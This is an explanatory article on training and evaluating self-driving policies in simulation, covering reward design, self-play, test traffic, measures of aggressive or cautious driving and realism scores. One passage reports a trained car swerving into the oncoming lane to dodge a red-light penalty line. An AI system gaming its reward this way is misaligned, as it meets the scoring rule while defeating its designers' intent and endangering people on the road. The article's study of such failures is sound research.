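# Aggressive and cautious self-driving policies in simulation: how learned driving style differs from human driving, and what this means for safety

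## How a driving policy is trained and tested in simulation

A driving policy is the software, usually a neural network, that turns what a self-driving car observes into steering, braking and acceleration many times a second. Many research groups now train policies in simulators, which are computer models of streets and traffic where a crash harms nobody and years of driving can be simulated in an hour. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) note in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* that learning to drive by trial and error takes far more experience than anyone could safely collect on real roads.

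### One car and one pedestrian

For example, a simulated car might be approaching a crosswalk, with its destination a little way beyond, as a pedestrian steps off the kerb. At each step, the simulator passes the policy a list of numbers describing the scene, the policy returns an action, and the simulator advances the whole scene by a tenth of a second. In the simulator that Sisask and colleagues use, an action combines one of seven accelerations, from −4 to +4 metres per second squared, with one of thirteen steering angles.

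At each step, the simulator also gives the policy a reward, a single number that scores what just happened. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, use a nearly minimal reward: +1 for coming within two metres of the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 for everything else. It has no terms for right of way or for whether pedestrians feel safe. Sisask and colleagues use eight terms, including a collision penalty that grows with speed, a small penalty for accelerating or braking harder than 3 metres per second squared, and a tiny bonus for every step on which the car keeps moving.

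A driving policy is trained on the reward formula as written, which can differ from what its designers intended. In the Tartu simulator of Sisask and colleagues, the penalty for running a red light applied only when the car crossed a line across the lane entering the junction. The trained car sometimes swung into the oncoming lane and drove around the line.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, by trial and error, so that the rewards it collects over time grow. Later rewards count for less. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a survey of the field, give the standard formula. Training maximises the expected value of

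r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies the value of a reward. Cornelisse and colleagues set it to 0.99.

Suppose the car at the crosswalk can reach its destination in four seconds by driving on ahead of the pedestrian, or in seven seconds by waiting. Four seconds is 40 steps, so the +1 for arriving is worth 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, at the start. If the car waits, arriving takes 70 steps and the reward is worth about 0.49. Hitting the pedestrian two seconds in, if that ends the run, is worth about −0.82. Driving on without a collision therefore ranks above waiting, and waiting ranks far above a crash. With this reward, the gap between driving on and waiting comes entirely from the discount factor, so the two would tie at γ = 1.

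The policy starts with random settings, so it drives randomly at first. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible action, and the simulator picks one according to those probabilities. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from a given situation. After a batch of steps, the training algorithm compares what followed each action with the critic's estimate, then makes actions that turned out better than estimated more probable and those that turned out worse less probable. Most of the work here uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far a single update can shift those probabilities. Cornelisse and colleagues ran this training loop for 20 billion steps, roughly 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one graphics card.

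### Imitation, scripted traffic and self-play

A policy can also learn without any reward, by imitating recordings of people driving. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, the algorithm compares the policy's action with the human's in each recorded situation and adjusts the network to reduce the average difference. If the recorded drivers stopped for pedestrians, the clone will mostly stop in scenes that resemble the recordings. But Rahmani and colleagues explain that a small error can put the car in a situation that no recorded driver was in, where the policy has no good example to follow, so its next error is larger. Near-misses are also scarce in ordinary driving logs, so the clone has the fewest examples of situations where a mistake would do the most harm.

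In reinforcement learning against fixed or scripted traffic, the other road users do not learn. The planner in *DriveZero* (2026) trained this way on 922,703 recorded street scenes. In half of them the surrounding traffic repeated its recorded movements, and in the other half simple rules drove the other cars. (The planner's discount factor is also 0.99, but its steps last a fifth of a second, so a second of delay reduces a reward by about 5%, compared with nearly 10% at ten steps a second.) The learner can make its own mistakes and recover from them, which a clone never does. But the recordings and rules that control the traffic stay the same throughout training, so the policy can come to depend on any regularity in how the traffic moves.

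In self-play, copies of the policy being trained control all the road users in the simulator. Early in training, pedestrians move as randomly as cars do, and both improve together. The largest published example is GIGAFLOW, a simulator from Apple. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used it to simulate 1.6 billion kilometres of driving, with up to 150 road users in each simulated world and one network controlling all the cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. To get varied behaviour from one network, they drew the weights of the reward terms at random for each road user and gave the network those weights as an input, a method called reward conditioning. It produces some road users that drive carefully, others that are likely to run red lights, and a very small number that will go against the flow of traffic.

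Self-play is looser in practice than its definition. In Sisask and colleagues' version, only the cars learn from one another, because the pedestrians follow paths computed in advance.

Self-play needs no human data, but Cornelisse and colleagues warn that without such data, copies of a policy can converge on "effective but 'alien' strategies" that work among the copies but clash with how people drive. To address this, they first fit a small model, the human anchor, to recorded human driving. They then penalise the policy during self-play for departing from that model.

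### What the simulated street contains

Most of this work uses simulators that represent a scene as a road map and a set of boxes, one for each road user, without camera images. The map consists of short line segments for lanes, road edges and sometimes crosswalks. In the set-up of Cornelisse and colleagues, the policy receives 1,124 numbers per step, describing the car's own state and goal, up to 128 nearby road segments, and up to 31 other road users within 50 metres. It gets the position, width, length, heading and speed of each of these road users, but no label identifies pedestrians, so the policy has to recognise them by their small size and low speed.

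These simulators represent road users as boxes, so they leave out cues that a human driver can see at a crosswalk, such as whether a pedestrian has looked up from a phone, leans forward, or waves the car through. Sisask and colleagues had to add a limit on tyre grip after their cars took sharp bends at physically impossible speeds, and their policy still detects every object perfectly, even behind a wall. GIGAFLOW adds noise and hides some objects. Researchers accept these simplifications because they make simulation fast. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that PufferDrive, the open-source simulator that both Sisask's and Cornelisse's groups use, has a step rate roughly 9,000 times that of an established planning simulator.

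Some newer simulators narrow the gap. *Pictura* (2026) renders the view from each driver's seat quickly enough for self-play, but shows people and vehicles as coloured blocks. In *AETHER* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues rebuild recorded streets in enough detail to feed a car's cameras and laser scanner, and add pedestrians that respond to the car. They built it to test finished systems, and observe that pedestrians in most comparable simulators are replayed, scripted or missing.

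The experiments repeatedly use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, nuPlan and CARLA. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo dataset, which holds 574 hours of traffic from six US cities, chosen for its interactions and cut into scenes of about nine seconds. nuPlan, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), combines 1,282 hours of manual driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore with a simulator and a scoring system. CARLA is an open-source simulator with synthetic towns, realistic graphics and hand-designed incidents, such as a pedestrian who darts into the road.

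The movements in recorded driving data are estimates. The validation study *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) traces errors in Waymo's data to sensor noise, blocked views and smoothing by the company's software. Each recording also lasts only nine seconds, which is enough to cover one crossing but hardly enough to show a driver's habits over a whole drive.

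### Who else is on the road during the test

After training, the policy drives in new scenes. Something has to control the other road users in those scenes, and the choice of controller matters more than it may seem.

**Log replay** has the other road users repeat recorded human movements without reacting to the car. Because the movements are real, a policy that drives as if others will yield where people do not will run into them. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore use replay to check whether a policy has picked up human conventions. But replay can't show how people would respond when the policy drives differently from the recorded driver. Suppose the recorded driver went first at a crosswalk while a pedestrian waited. If the policy stops to let the pedestrian cross, the pedestrian stays on the kerb until the recording has them walk, so stopping only causes delay. If instead the recorded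 driver waited and the policy cuts across just in front of the pedestrian, the pedestrian keeps walking at the same pace. If the car and pedestrian miss each other by half a metre, the test records neither a collision nor any sign that the pedestrian was frightened.

Replayed cars also drive into the back of a tested car that slows down where the human driver did not. *NuPlan* (2021), the paper that announced the benchmark, attributed most failures in replay tests to traffic that does not react. Benchmarks therefore count at-fault collisions separately, using rules about who was moving and where the contact occurred. Under the rules of Distelzweig and colleagues, a car is at fault if it drives into something ahead of it, but not if it is stationary. This only partly corrects the results, since Li and colleagues found that replay inflated total collisions but under-counted those that the tested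 car caused.

**Rule-based traffic** does react. The usual rule is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle in front:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the desired speed, s the actual gap and s\* the desired gap. The exponent δ, often 4, controls how sharply acceleration falls near the desired speed. With δ = 4, an IDM car at two-thirds of its desired speed accelerates at about 0.55a when the gap is twice s\*, slows at about 0.2a when the gap equals s\*, and brakes at about 3.2a when the gap is half s\*.

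IDM traffic removes many of the false rear-end crashes and lets a scene continue after the tested car departs from the recording. It tests whether a policy can cope with cars that respond to it, but it is a poor test of negotiation because the formula covers only speed along a path. *nuPlan-R* (2025) shows an IDM car at a junction that always takes the right of way, where people would sometimes give it up. The paper also scores the human driver's recorded drive on nuPlan's 100-point scale, which combines safety, progress, legality and comfort. The drive scored about 76 among IDM cars and 94 among cars controlled by a model fitted to human driving. Some loss was to be expected because a recorded drive cannot adapt to new traffic, but the 18-point gap shows that the score depends on the simulated traffic as well as the driver.

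In nuPlan's reactive mode, Karnchanachari and colleagues apply IDM only to vehicles. They still replay the recorded movements of pedestrians and cyclists, whose behaviour they consider too uncooperative to model easily. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined their policy's 15 collisions on nuPlan and found that four involved replayed pedestrians walking into a car that had stopped or was trying to avoid them.

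The remaining option is to test the policy among **copies of itself**, as in self-play training. This shows whether the copies can drive together, for example without jamming a junction, but not whether the policy works well among other kinds of drivers, because every copy shares the habits that the others rely on. Distelzweig and colleagues found collision rates near zero among copies and about ten times higher when the same policies drove among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). More training did not close the gap.

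A fourth kind of traffic, learned from human recordings but able to react to the tested car, is becoming more common. It helps, but less than one might hope. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) reports far fewer collisions with such traffic than with replay once the tested car departs from the log, but the models that matched human recordings most closely did not always react best. The underlying difficulty, as Rahmani and colleagues point out, is that the simulation has to predict how people would have responded to the tested car from recordings of how they responded to a different driver.

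### Two clean runs

Two policies could drive the crosswalk scene in different styles. One slows early, stops well short of the line and moves off once the pedestrian has reached the far kerb. The other holds its speed and clears the crosswalk a second before the pedestrian would have reached its lane. Cornelisse and colleagues' main score gives a run 1 if the car arrives in time without colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Both runs therefore score 1, though a passenger or the pedestrian would notice the difference at once. The open questions are how to describe and measure that difference, why training would favour one policy over the other, and whether the second is any less safe.

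## What aggressive, cautious, assertive and abrupt mean

The two cars at the crosswalk differ in whether they go first, how much room they leave and how suddenly they slow down. In everyday speech, "aggressive" can refer to any of these, so measuring them requires more specific terms.

A car drives aggressively if it leaves smaller margins of time or space than human drivers do in the same situation, and cautiously if it leaves larger ones. The other two terms don't depend on these margins. A car drives assertively if it goes first when it could have waited, and abruptly if it changes speed or direction sharply or suddenly.

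Aggressive and cautious are two ends of one scale, but assertiveness and abruptness vary independently of it. A car that goes ahead of a pedestrian who is still six seconds from its lane is both assertive and cautious. A car that lets the pedestrian go first, then pulls away when they are barely out of its path, is aggressive but not assertive. Passing half a metre from someone at a steady speed is aggressive but not abrupt. Braking at 6.25 m/s² from 10 m/s with a pedestrian 32 metres ahead is abrupt but very cautious, because the car stops 24 metres short of them.

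In *DriveDNA*, a dataset of everyday driving by 465 people, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) define style as the stable patterns in how one driver's vehicle moves under comparable conditions, so a single stop is not enough to establish a style. When they matched one-minute stretches of driving by vehicle model, speed and kind of traffic, simple summary statistics were little better than chance at telling whether two stretches came from the same driver. Much of the apparent style in raw driving statistics therefore comes from driving conditions, although learned representations did retain information about the driver.

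Other researchers use these words differently. In some of the work below, "assertive" means keeping slightly smaller margins than normal, and "assertiveness" means accelerating and braking hard.

### Measuring margins

Time to collision (TTC) is the number of seconds until contact if both road users keep their current speed and direction. If they are on the same line, it is the gap between them divided by the speed at which it is closing. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) sets TTC to infinity when the gap is not closing and to zero when the road users overlap.

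Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. If a pedestrian steps out of a car's path at 5.0 seconds and the car reaches that spot at 6.2 seconds, the PET is 1.2 seconds.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They also collected reference values from traffic law, engineering standards and studies of human drivers. The table uses their values, except for the accepted gap, which comes from *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026), a study of drivers changing lanes in front of other cars in Waymo's recordings.

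| Measure | How to compute it | Reference values |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | gap ÷ closing speed | depends on the situation; compare with a driver who takes 1.5 s to react |
| Post-encroachment time | second party's arrival − first party's departure | under 1 s, a serious conflict; over 2 s, normal |
| Following distance, as time headway | gap to the car ahead ÷ own speed | highway mean 1.42 s; about 2.5% of drivers below 0.5 s |
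| Accepted gap | space or time that someone judges enough to move into | median about 9.6 m when cutting in front of a human-driven car |
| Deceleration | loss of speed ÷ time | near pedestrians, about 10% of human values exceed 2.0 m/s² and 1% exceed 3.8 m/s² |
| Jerk | change in acceleration ÷ time | no single value; compare with drivers in similar traffic |

Time to collision can understate or overstate the risk of a crash. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) notes that it is undefined when the two parties are not on a collision course, so it may not flag a car that is going to miss someone by half a metre. It overstated the risk in one of the Autoware tests, in which an oncoming car strayed from its lane. The formula used only the distance along the road, so in 20 runs time to collision fell below a tenth of a second even though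 the two cars passed side by side without touching.

The same run can also be cautious by one margin and aggressive by another. In another test, a car in the next lane drifted towards Autoware's path. Time to collision put 71 of 108 runs in the most cautious of five categories, but 55 were aggressive when measured by how much of the original gap remained, so at least 18 runs were in both groups. Liu and colleagues categorised each run by its worst measure, which makes sense for a safety test but hides these differences.

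A signed post-encroachment time combines two facts, who crossed first and by how much. In the Autoware study, the value is positive if the other party crossed first and negative if the car did, and anything below 1 second counts as aggressive. Taken literally, this rule makes every car that goes first aggressive, even one that clears the crosswalk four seconds ahead of the pedestrian. It is better to use the sign to judge whether the car was assertive and the absolute value to measure the margin.

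An accepted gap depends on both parties, so it is a poor measure of either one alone. Drivers who cut in front of Waymo's cars accepted a median gap of 7.58 metres, 1.99 metres less than in front of human-driven cars. The other drivers chose these small gaps, but according to the study, Waymo's cars follow at a greater distance and so may leave more room to cut in.

Pedestrians also vary in the gaps they accept. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies showing that people settle for shorter gaps after a long wait. Some of the studies also found that, for the same time to arrival, people cross more readily in front of a faster car. The faster car is then further away, since four seconds is 60 metres at 15 m/s and 20 metres at 5 m/s.

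### Measuring abruptness

The same deceleration can be ordinary in one situation and extreme in another. Liu and colleagues cite a median deceleration of 3.0 m/s² for drivers who brake for a light that has just turned yellow. Near a pedestrian, that would be among the hardest tenth of human decelerations.

Jerk measures how quickly acceleration changes. A driver who builds up to 3 m/s² of braking over a second produces a jerk of 3 m/s³. In a simulator where the policy picks a new acceleration every tenth of a second, a switch from +4 to −4 m/s² from one step to the next produces a jerk of 80 m/s³. In *DriveDNA*, Wang and colleagues call a minute of driving high in jerk if its jerk is in the top fifth for that kind of traffic.

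The clearest attempt to score smoothness separately from margins comes from Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They first discard trajectories that fail tests of safety and progress. For each remaining quantity f, such as peak braking, they take a policy's median m and compare it with the human median:

z = (m_policy − m_human) / σ

where σ is the spread of that median across the policies and the human reference. The harshness score H averages z over peak acceleration, peak braking and two kinds of jerk. The proximity score P averages −z over headway, time to collision and distances to other road users. The human reference is zero on both, a positive H means more abrupt than the human reference, and a positive P means closer.

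Their policies scored similarly on a standard benchmark, between 0.90 and 0.94 out of 1, but H ranged from 0.05 to 3.24. The choice of policy explained 46% of the variation in sideways jerk, a measure of abruptness, but only 0.5% of the variation in average speed, which depended almost entirely on the road and traffic.

The evidence on proximity is weaker. Even the smoothest of the planner's learned styles kept smaller gaps than the human reference, as expected if the two scores are independent. But most of the test scenes were open roads with little interaction, and the initial filter includes a time-to-collision test, which removes some of the closest driving before scoring. Zheng and colleagues treat P as preliminary.

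### Two cars that stop in the same place

Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s has to stop 2 metres short of a pedestrian standing in its path. With constant braking, it needs to decelerate at v²/2d, where v is its speed and d is the distance available for braking.

The first car starts to brake 32 metres away, at a time to collision of 3.2 seconds. It has 30 metres to stop in, so it must decelerate at 100/60, or about 1.7 m/s². The second car starts to brake 10 metres away, at a time to collision of 1.0 second. It has 8 metres to stop in, so it must decelerate at 6.25 m/s². Both cars stop 2 metres short without hitting anyone, so a test that measures only collisions or the final distance gives them the same result.

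If each car starts braking half a second later, it travels another 5 metres first. The first car then has 25 metres left and needs to brake at 2 m/s², which is still close to ordinary human braking. The second car is only 5 metres from the pedestrian. If it brakes at 6.25 m/s² as before, it hits them at about 6 m/s. Stopping just before contact would take 10 m/s², but Liu and colleagues put the limit on a dry road at about 7.06 m/s². Even braking at that limit, the car would hit the pedestrian at 5.4 m/s.

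The second car is abrupt, and it is also aggressive because it leaves little time to spare. Liu and colleagues score aggressiveness on a logarithmic scale, using a driver's lowest time to collision. A score of 0 matches a driver who brakes immediately to stop 4 metres short, and a score of 1 matches a driver who first takes 1.5 seconds to react. Scores of 1.5 or more count as aggressive. If the pedestrian stepped out when the cars were 32 metres away, the first car's lowest time to collision is 1.5 seconds, which scores about 0.8 and is within the normal range. The second car's lowest is 0.8 seconds, which scores about 2.5.

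But if the pedestrian stepped out only 10 metres ahead, the second car had no gentler way to stop. Its hard braking would then be a good emergency response, but weak evidence of its style. Style is a choice among available ways of driving, so it has to be measured from the moment when the car could first have acted. *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* applied the same principle in its experiment. Its aggressive cars approached a crosswalk at 15.6 m/s, like the other cars, but began to react to the pedestrian much later.

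### Style, law and safety outcomes

Aggressive driving can be legal. Human drivers on highways keep an average headway of 1.42 seconds, less than half the 3 seconds that driving manuals recommend. German law treats a headway below 0.9 seconds as dangerous. A policy that follows the manual is cautious compared with human drivers, and one that keeps 1 second is aggressive but within the German limit. For overtaking a pedestrian or cyclist in town, Germany requires 1.5 metres of clearance, and many US states require 0.9 metres. Drivers observed overtaking pedestrians left between 0.9 and 2.0 metres on average, so ordinary human driving can be legal in those states but illegal in Germany.

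A cautious style doesn't guarantee safety either. Autoware followed other cars at a median headway of 8.5 seconds. At crosswalks it never hit a pedestrian in 150 runs, and it usually waited several seconds after the pedestrian had gone. But when a pedestrian walking beside the road suddenly turned to cross where there was no crosswalk, the car hit them in 79% of runs. The testers excluded situations in which no car could stop and gave the software the true positions of all road users, so poor vision didn't cause these collisions. Across whole simulated trips, Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver.

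At a roundabout it had the opposite problem. It held its right of way against cars that were pushing in, and reacted only once they were in its path. This driving was legal and assertive, but it led to repeated crashes.

Safety outcomes therefore need their own measures. The **at-fault collision rate** is the share of test runs with a contact that the benchmark's rules attribute to the controlled car. It leaves out near misses, so both cars in the braking example score zero. It can also miss collisions that a car's style provokes. The companion to the Autoware study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), warns that a car which brakes harder or earlier than others expect may cause another car to hit it from behind, and fault rules usually assign blame to the car behind. The rules can also wrongly assign fault to the controlled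 car. Cornelisse and colleagues report at-fault contacts in which a replayed car had cut in so sharply that almost no physically possible response would have avoided the contact.

The rate also counts a scrape and a high-speed crash equally. The **change in velocity at impact**, or Δv, distinguishes them and is a common proxy for the occupants' risk of injury. Cornelisse and colleagues compared self-play policies with and without a human anchor on 10,000 scenes. Policies without the anchor had 213 at-fault collisions with a mean Δv of 2.10 m/s, while those with it had 62 with a mean of 1.78 m/s. The means are fairly close, but Δv exceeded 15 mph (6.7 m/s) in 23.3% of the collisions without the anchor, compared with 2.0% of those with it. The risk of serious injury rises substantially above that speed change.

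Like the collision rate, Δv doesn't account for near misses, and the car's Δv can greatly understate how severe a collision is for a pedestrian. If two bodies move together after an impact, each one's Δv is the closing speed multiplied by the other's share of the total mass. When a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 6 m/s, the car's Δv is about 0.3 m/s and the pedestrian's is about 5.7 m/s.

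### Some hard cases

A car may creep forward while someone is still on the crossing. If it is moving at 1 m/s and is 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's path when they leave it, its post-encroachment time is 2.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues would call that conservative, but the time is long only because the car is slow. Its clearance is mildly aggressive, because their normal range begins at 3 metres. The car isn't assertive as long as the pedestrian goes first, but it becomes assertive if the pedestrian stops and lets it through.

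A car that waits a long time at a crosswalk and then brakes hard for the next pedestrian is cautious in one phase and abrupt in another, and calling it "normal" on average would misdescribe both. A car can also respond in much the same way to situations that need different responses. When other cars cut in ahead of Autoware, it braked at an average of 1.65 to 2.07 m/s² in every run, although the deceleration it needed ranged from 0.11 to 4.88 m/s². It therefore braked far harder than necessary in the easy cases and too gently in the hardest one.

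A fast car with large margins is harder to classify. *Using Graph-Theoretic Machine Learning to Predict Human Driver Behavior* (Chandra, Bera and Manocha, 2021) follows an older scheme in which a general style consists of specific habits. It lists speeding, overtaking and weaving as aggressive, and driving slowly as conservative. By the margin definition, speed matters through the margins it leaves, so a car that speeds but slows early and keeps its distance is not aggressive towards anyone it can see, though it may be towards people who are hidden. Braking as hard as a dry road allows, a car needs about 7 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 16 metres from 15 m/s, not counting reaction time, so the faster car has much less margin for a child who steps out from between parked vans.

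### Is "aggressive" in the eye of the observer?

Arguably, people rather than formulas decide what counts as aggressive. Observers disagree with each other, and one person can judge the same driving differently on two occasions. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), researchers drove participants towards a pedestrian in a calm or a dynamic style. One participant, warned beforehand that the dynamic style was more aggressive, found a repeated run harsher than the first and was surprised to learn that the two were the same.

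Culture and personality also affect how people judge a driving style. In *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024), Spanish participants rated moderate braking as less aggressive, and emergency braking as more aggressive, than Australians did. The Australians felt safer with the emergency braking. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (Peng, Merat and colleagues, 2022), 24 people rode in a motion simulator that replayed a defensive human drive, an aggressive human drive and a drive by a machine-learned controller. Participants found the defensive drive more comfortable than the other two, but those who scored high on sensation seeking rated the aggressive drive as more natural, which the researchers had defined as closest to one's own driving.

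Observers also conflate these qualities. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), drivers merged alongside simulated automated cars. One called the cars "aggressive, reckless", and another complained of abrupt speed changes.

Having software judge driving style doesn't solve this. *StyleDrive* (2025) labels driving clips with a combination of rules and a vision-language model, a system that interprets images and text. A clip counts as aggressive if either method labels it so, but as conservative only if both do. Zheng and colleagues checked these labels and found that the median speed in the "conservative" clips was 0.45 m/s. Many of the cars were standing in traffic, so the label mostly detected stationary cars rather than style. After accounting for the scene, the labels explained under 4% of the variation in harshness, while which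 policy was driving explained 23%. This comparison somewhat favours the policies, because every policy drove the same scenes, while the labels sort only one human drive per scene.

The objection is right that people draw the line in different places, but they agree more about which of two drives is closer to it. In the facial-emotion study, every participant correctly told the calm style from the dynamic one when the car met a pedestrian. Measured margins can therefore show how a car drove compared with people, while ratings can show how that felt to someone in or near it.

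The same policy could be ordinary in one city and aggressive in another, so anyone who calls a policy aggressive should say which drivers they are comparing it with. The human braking figures above come from recordings in a few US cities, and Liu and colleagues set several of their other thresholds by engineering judgment.

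## How closeness to human driving is scored

A policy can be human-like without being safe or cautious, since some people drive distracted and hit pedestrians at crosswalks. A car that never moves is safe but not human-like. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that such a policy can bring the collision rate to zero, so measuring realism requires a comparison with recorded driving.

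In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse defines human-likeness as "blending in", meaning behavior that is statistically consistent with that of human drivers. The definition rests on the assumption that cars will coordinate better with people on real roads if they blend in.

### Which human?

A driving policy could be compared with an average driver, a careful driver or the whole range of drivers. An average can describe behavior that no real driver shows. If half of drivers go ahead of a pedestrian and half wait, averaging their positions at each moment gives a path on which the car may reach the crosswalk at the same time as the pedestrian.

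Cornelisse and colleagues fit their human anchor to a fairly careful driver. They use only the movements of Waymo's own expert-driven vehicle, because those recordings are the cleanest and the researchers can't be sure how well the surrounding people drove. "Human-like" in their work means close to a professional test driver, which is not the same standard as the "careful and competent" driver in British law.

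For Waymo's challenge, Montali and colleagues define realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour, including distracted drivers, and they warn that methods designed to minimise collisions cut off the tail of that distribution. This definition suits simulated traffic, which should expose a tested car to the kinds of people it will meet on the road, but it is less appropriate for the tested car itself, which should not be distracted as often as people are. The challenge was meant for simulated traffic, but researchers now use its score for driving policies too.

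### How the realism score works

The calculation has five steps:

1. A model receives a map and about one second of recorded movement. It then simulates the next eight seconds for every road user present, up to 128 of them, and does so 32 times.
2. The scoring software computes features such as speed and distance to the nearest object, for each road user at each tenth of a second, in the simulated runs and in the recording.
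3. It pools each road user's simulated values for a feature into a histogram. With 32 runs of 80 steps, that is 2,560 values. It also adds a small amount to every bin so that no value has zero probability.
4. It looks up the probability of each recorded value in that histogram and takes the geometric mean over time. This is the feature's likelihood.
5. It averages the likelihoods over road users and scenes, then combines the features in a weighted mean.

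For one feature, with p(xₜ) as the probability of the recorded value at step t, the likelihood is

m = exp[(1/T) · Σ ln p(xₜ)]

Suppose the speed histogram has only two bins, slow and fast, and the recorded driver at the crosswalk is slow half the time and fast the other half. A policy that does the same gives each bin a probability of 0.5, so its likelihood is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. A policy that is slow only a tenth of the time gets √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3.

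An exact copy of the recording gets only 0.5 in this example. In the challenge, a model that copied the recorded movements scored 0.722 overall, which Montali and colleagues treat as the practical maximum. Pooling also discards timing, so a car that slows before the crosswalk can get the same speed likelihood as one that slows just after it.

Collisions and leaving the road are scored differently, as a yes or a no for each run. If the recorded driver didn't crash and the policy crashes in 8 of 32 runs, the collision likelihood is about 0.75.

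*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists the weights in the 2025 version, which sum to 1:

| Group | Feature | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Kinematic | speed, acceleration, turning rate, change in turning rate | 0.05 each |
| Interactive | collision | 0.25 |
| Interactive | distance to nearest object, time to collision | 0.20 together |
| Map | leaving the road | 0.25 |
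| Map | distance to road edge, running a red light | 0.05 each |

Half of the score therefore depends on collisions and leaving the road, which are rare in ordinary driving. Speed and acceleration together make up a tenth, and jerk has no feature of its own, so two policies with clearly different styles can get similar totals.

The score is sensitive to variety in a model's predictions. Montali and colleagues found that a model scored 11% higher when it produced 32 different futures per scene than when it repeated its most likely future 32 times.

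### Versions and comparisons

Waymo has changed the calculation several times. In December 2023 it corrected how it detects collisions and off-road driving, and it keeps the earlier results on a separate page, *Sim Agents (v0)*. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), which describes that year's winning entry, reports a score of 0.517. Montali and colleagues list the same entry at 0.645 after the correction.

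According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* pages, the 2024 version made the estimates of speed and acceleration smoother, and the 2025 version added the red-light feature and limited the time-to-collision measure to vehicles. The 2025 version is the current one because there is no formal competition in 2026, though the leaderboards remain open, according to Waymo's *Challenges* page.

Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for SUMO, a traffic simulator whose cars follow hand-written rules. That score uses the 2024 version of the scoring, so it doesn't show that SUMO is better than the 2023 winner, which scored 0.645. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) still uses nine features and the original weighting, in which collisions and road departures count twice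 as much as any other feature.

The test conditions also differ. The main experiment in *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025), a study of self-play with a human anchor, scores only vehicles, on 2% of the validation scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues give each car its recorded driver's final position, which the official test keeps hidden. Scores are safe to compare only if they were computed in the same way on the same scenes.

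Small differences in score can also matter more than they appear to, because the usable range is narrow. On scenes without recorded collisions or off-road driving, Cornelisse found that a random policy scored 0.454 and a copy of the recording scored 0.820, so a difference of 0.04 is about a tenth of that range.

### Comparing choices: Kullback-Leibler divergence

The realism score needs a recording of what happened next. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead compares the probabilities that two drivers assign to their possible actions in the same situation, so it can serve as a penalty at every step of training. For distributions P and Q over the same actions,

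D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · ln[P(a)/Q(a)]

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, and the order can change which policy counts as more human. Here are invented probabilities for a human anchor and two policies as they approach a crosswalk:

| Driver | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate | D(human‖policy) | D(policy‖human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human anchor | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
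| Policy that nearly always brakes | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Policy that sometimes accelerates | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The last figure, for example, is 0.50 · ln(0.50/0.70) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.29) + 0.20 · ln(0.20/0.01), or −0.17 + 0.01 + 0.60.

When the human distribution comes first, the score penalizes a policy most for failing to do things that people often do, such as holding their speed, so the policy that sometimes accelerates looks closer to human. When the policy's distribution comes first, the largest penalty is for doing things that people hardly ever do, such as accelerating towards a crosswalk, and the ranking reverses.

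When measuring closeness to human driving, Cornelisse and colleagues put the human anchor before the policy, and Chang and colleagues reverse the order. Putting the policy first gives better protection in theory against rare, alarming actions, but there is little evidence that the order matters much in practice. Chang and colleagues tried both orders for one of their comparison methods, and their main conclusions stayed the same.

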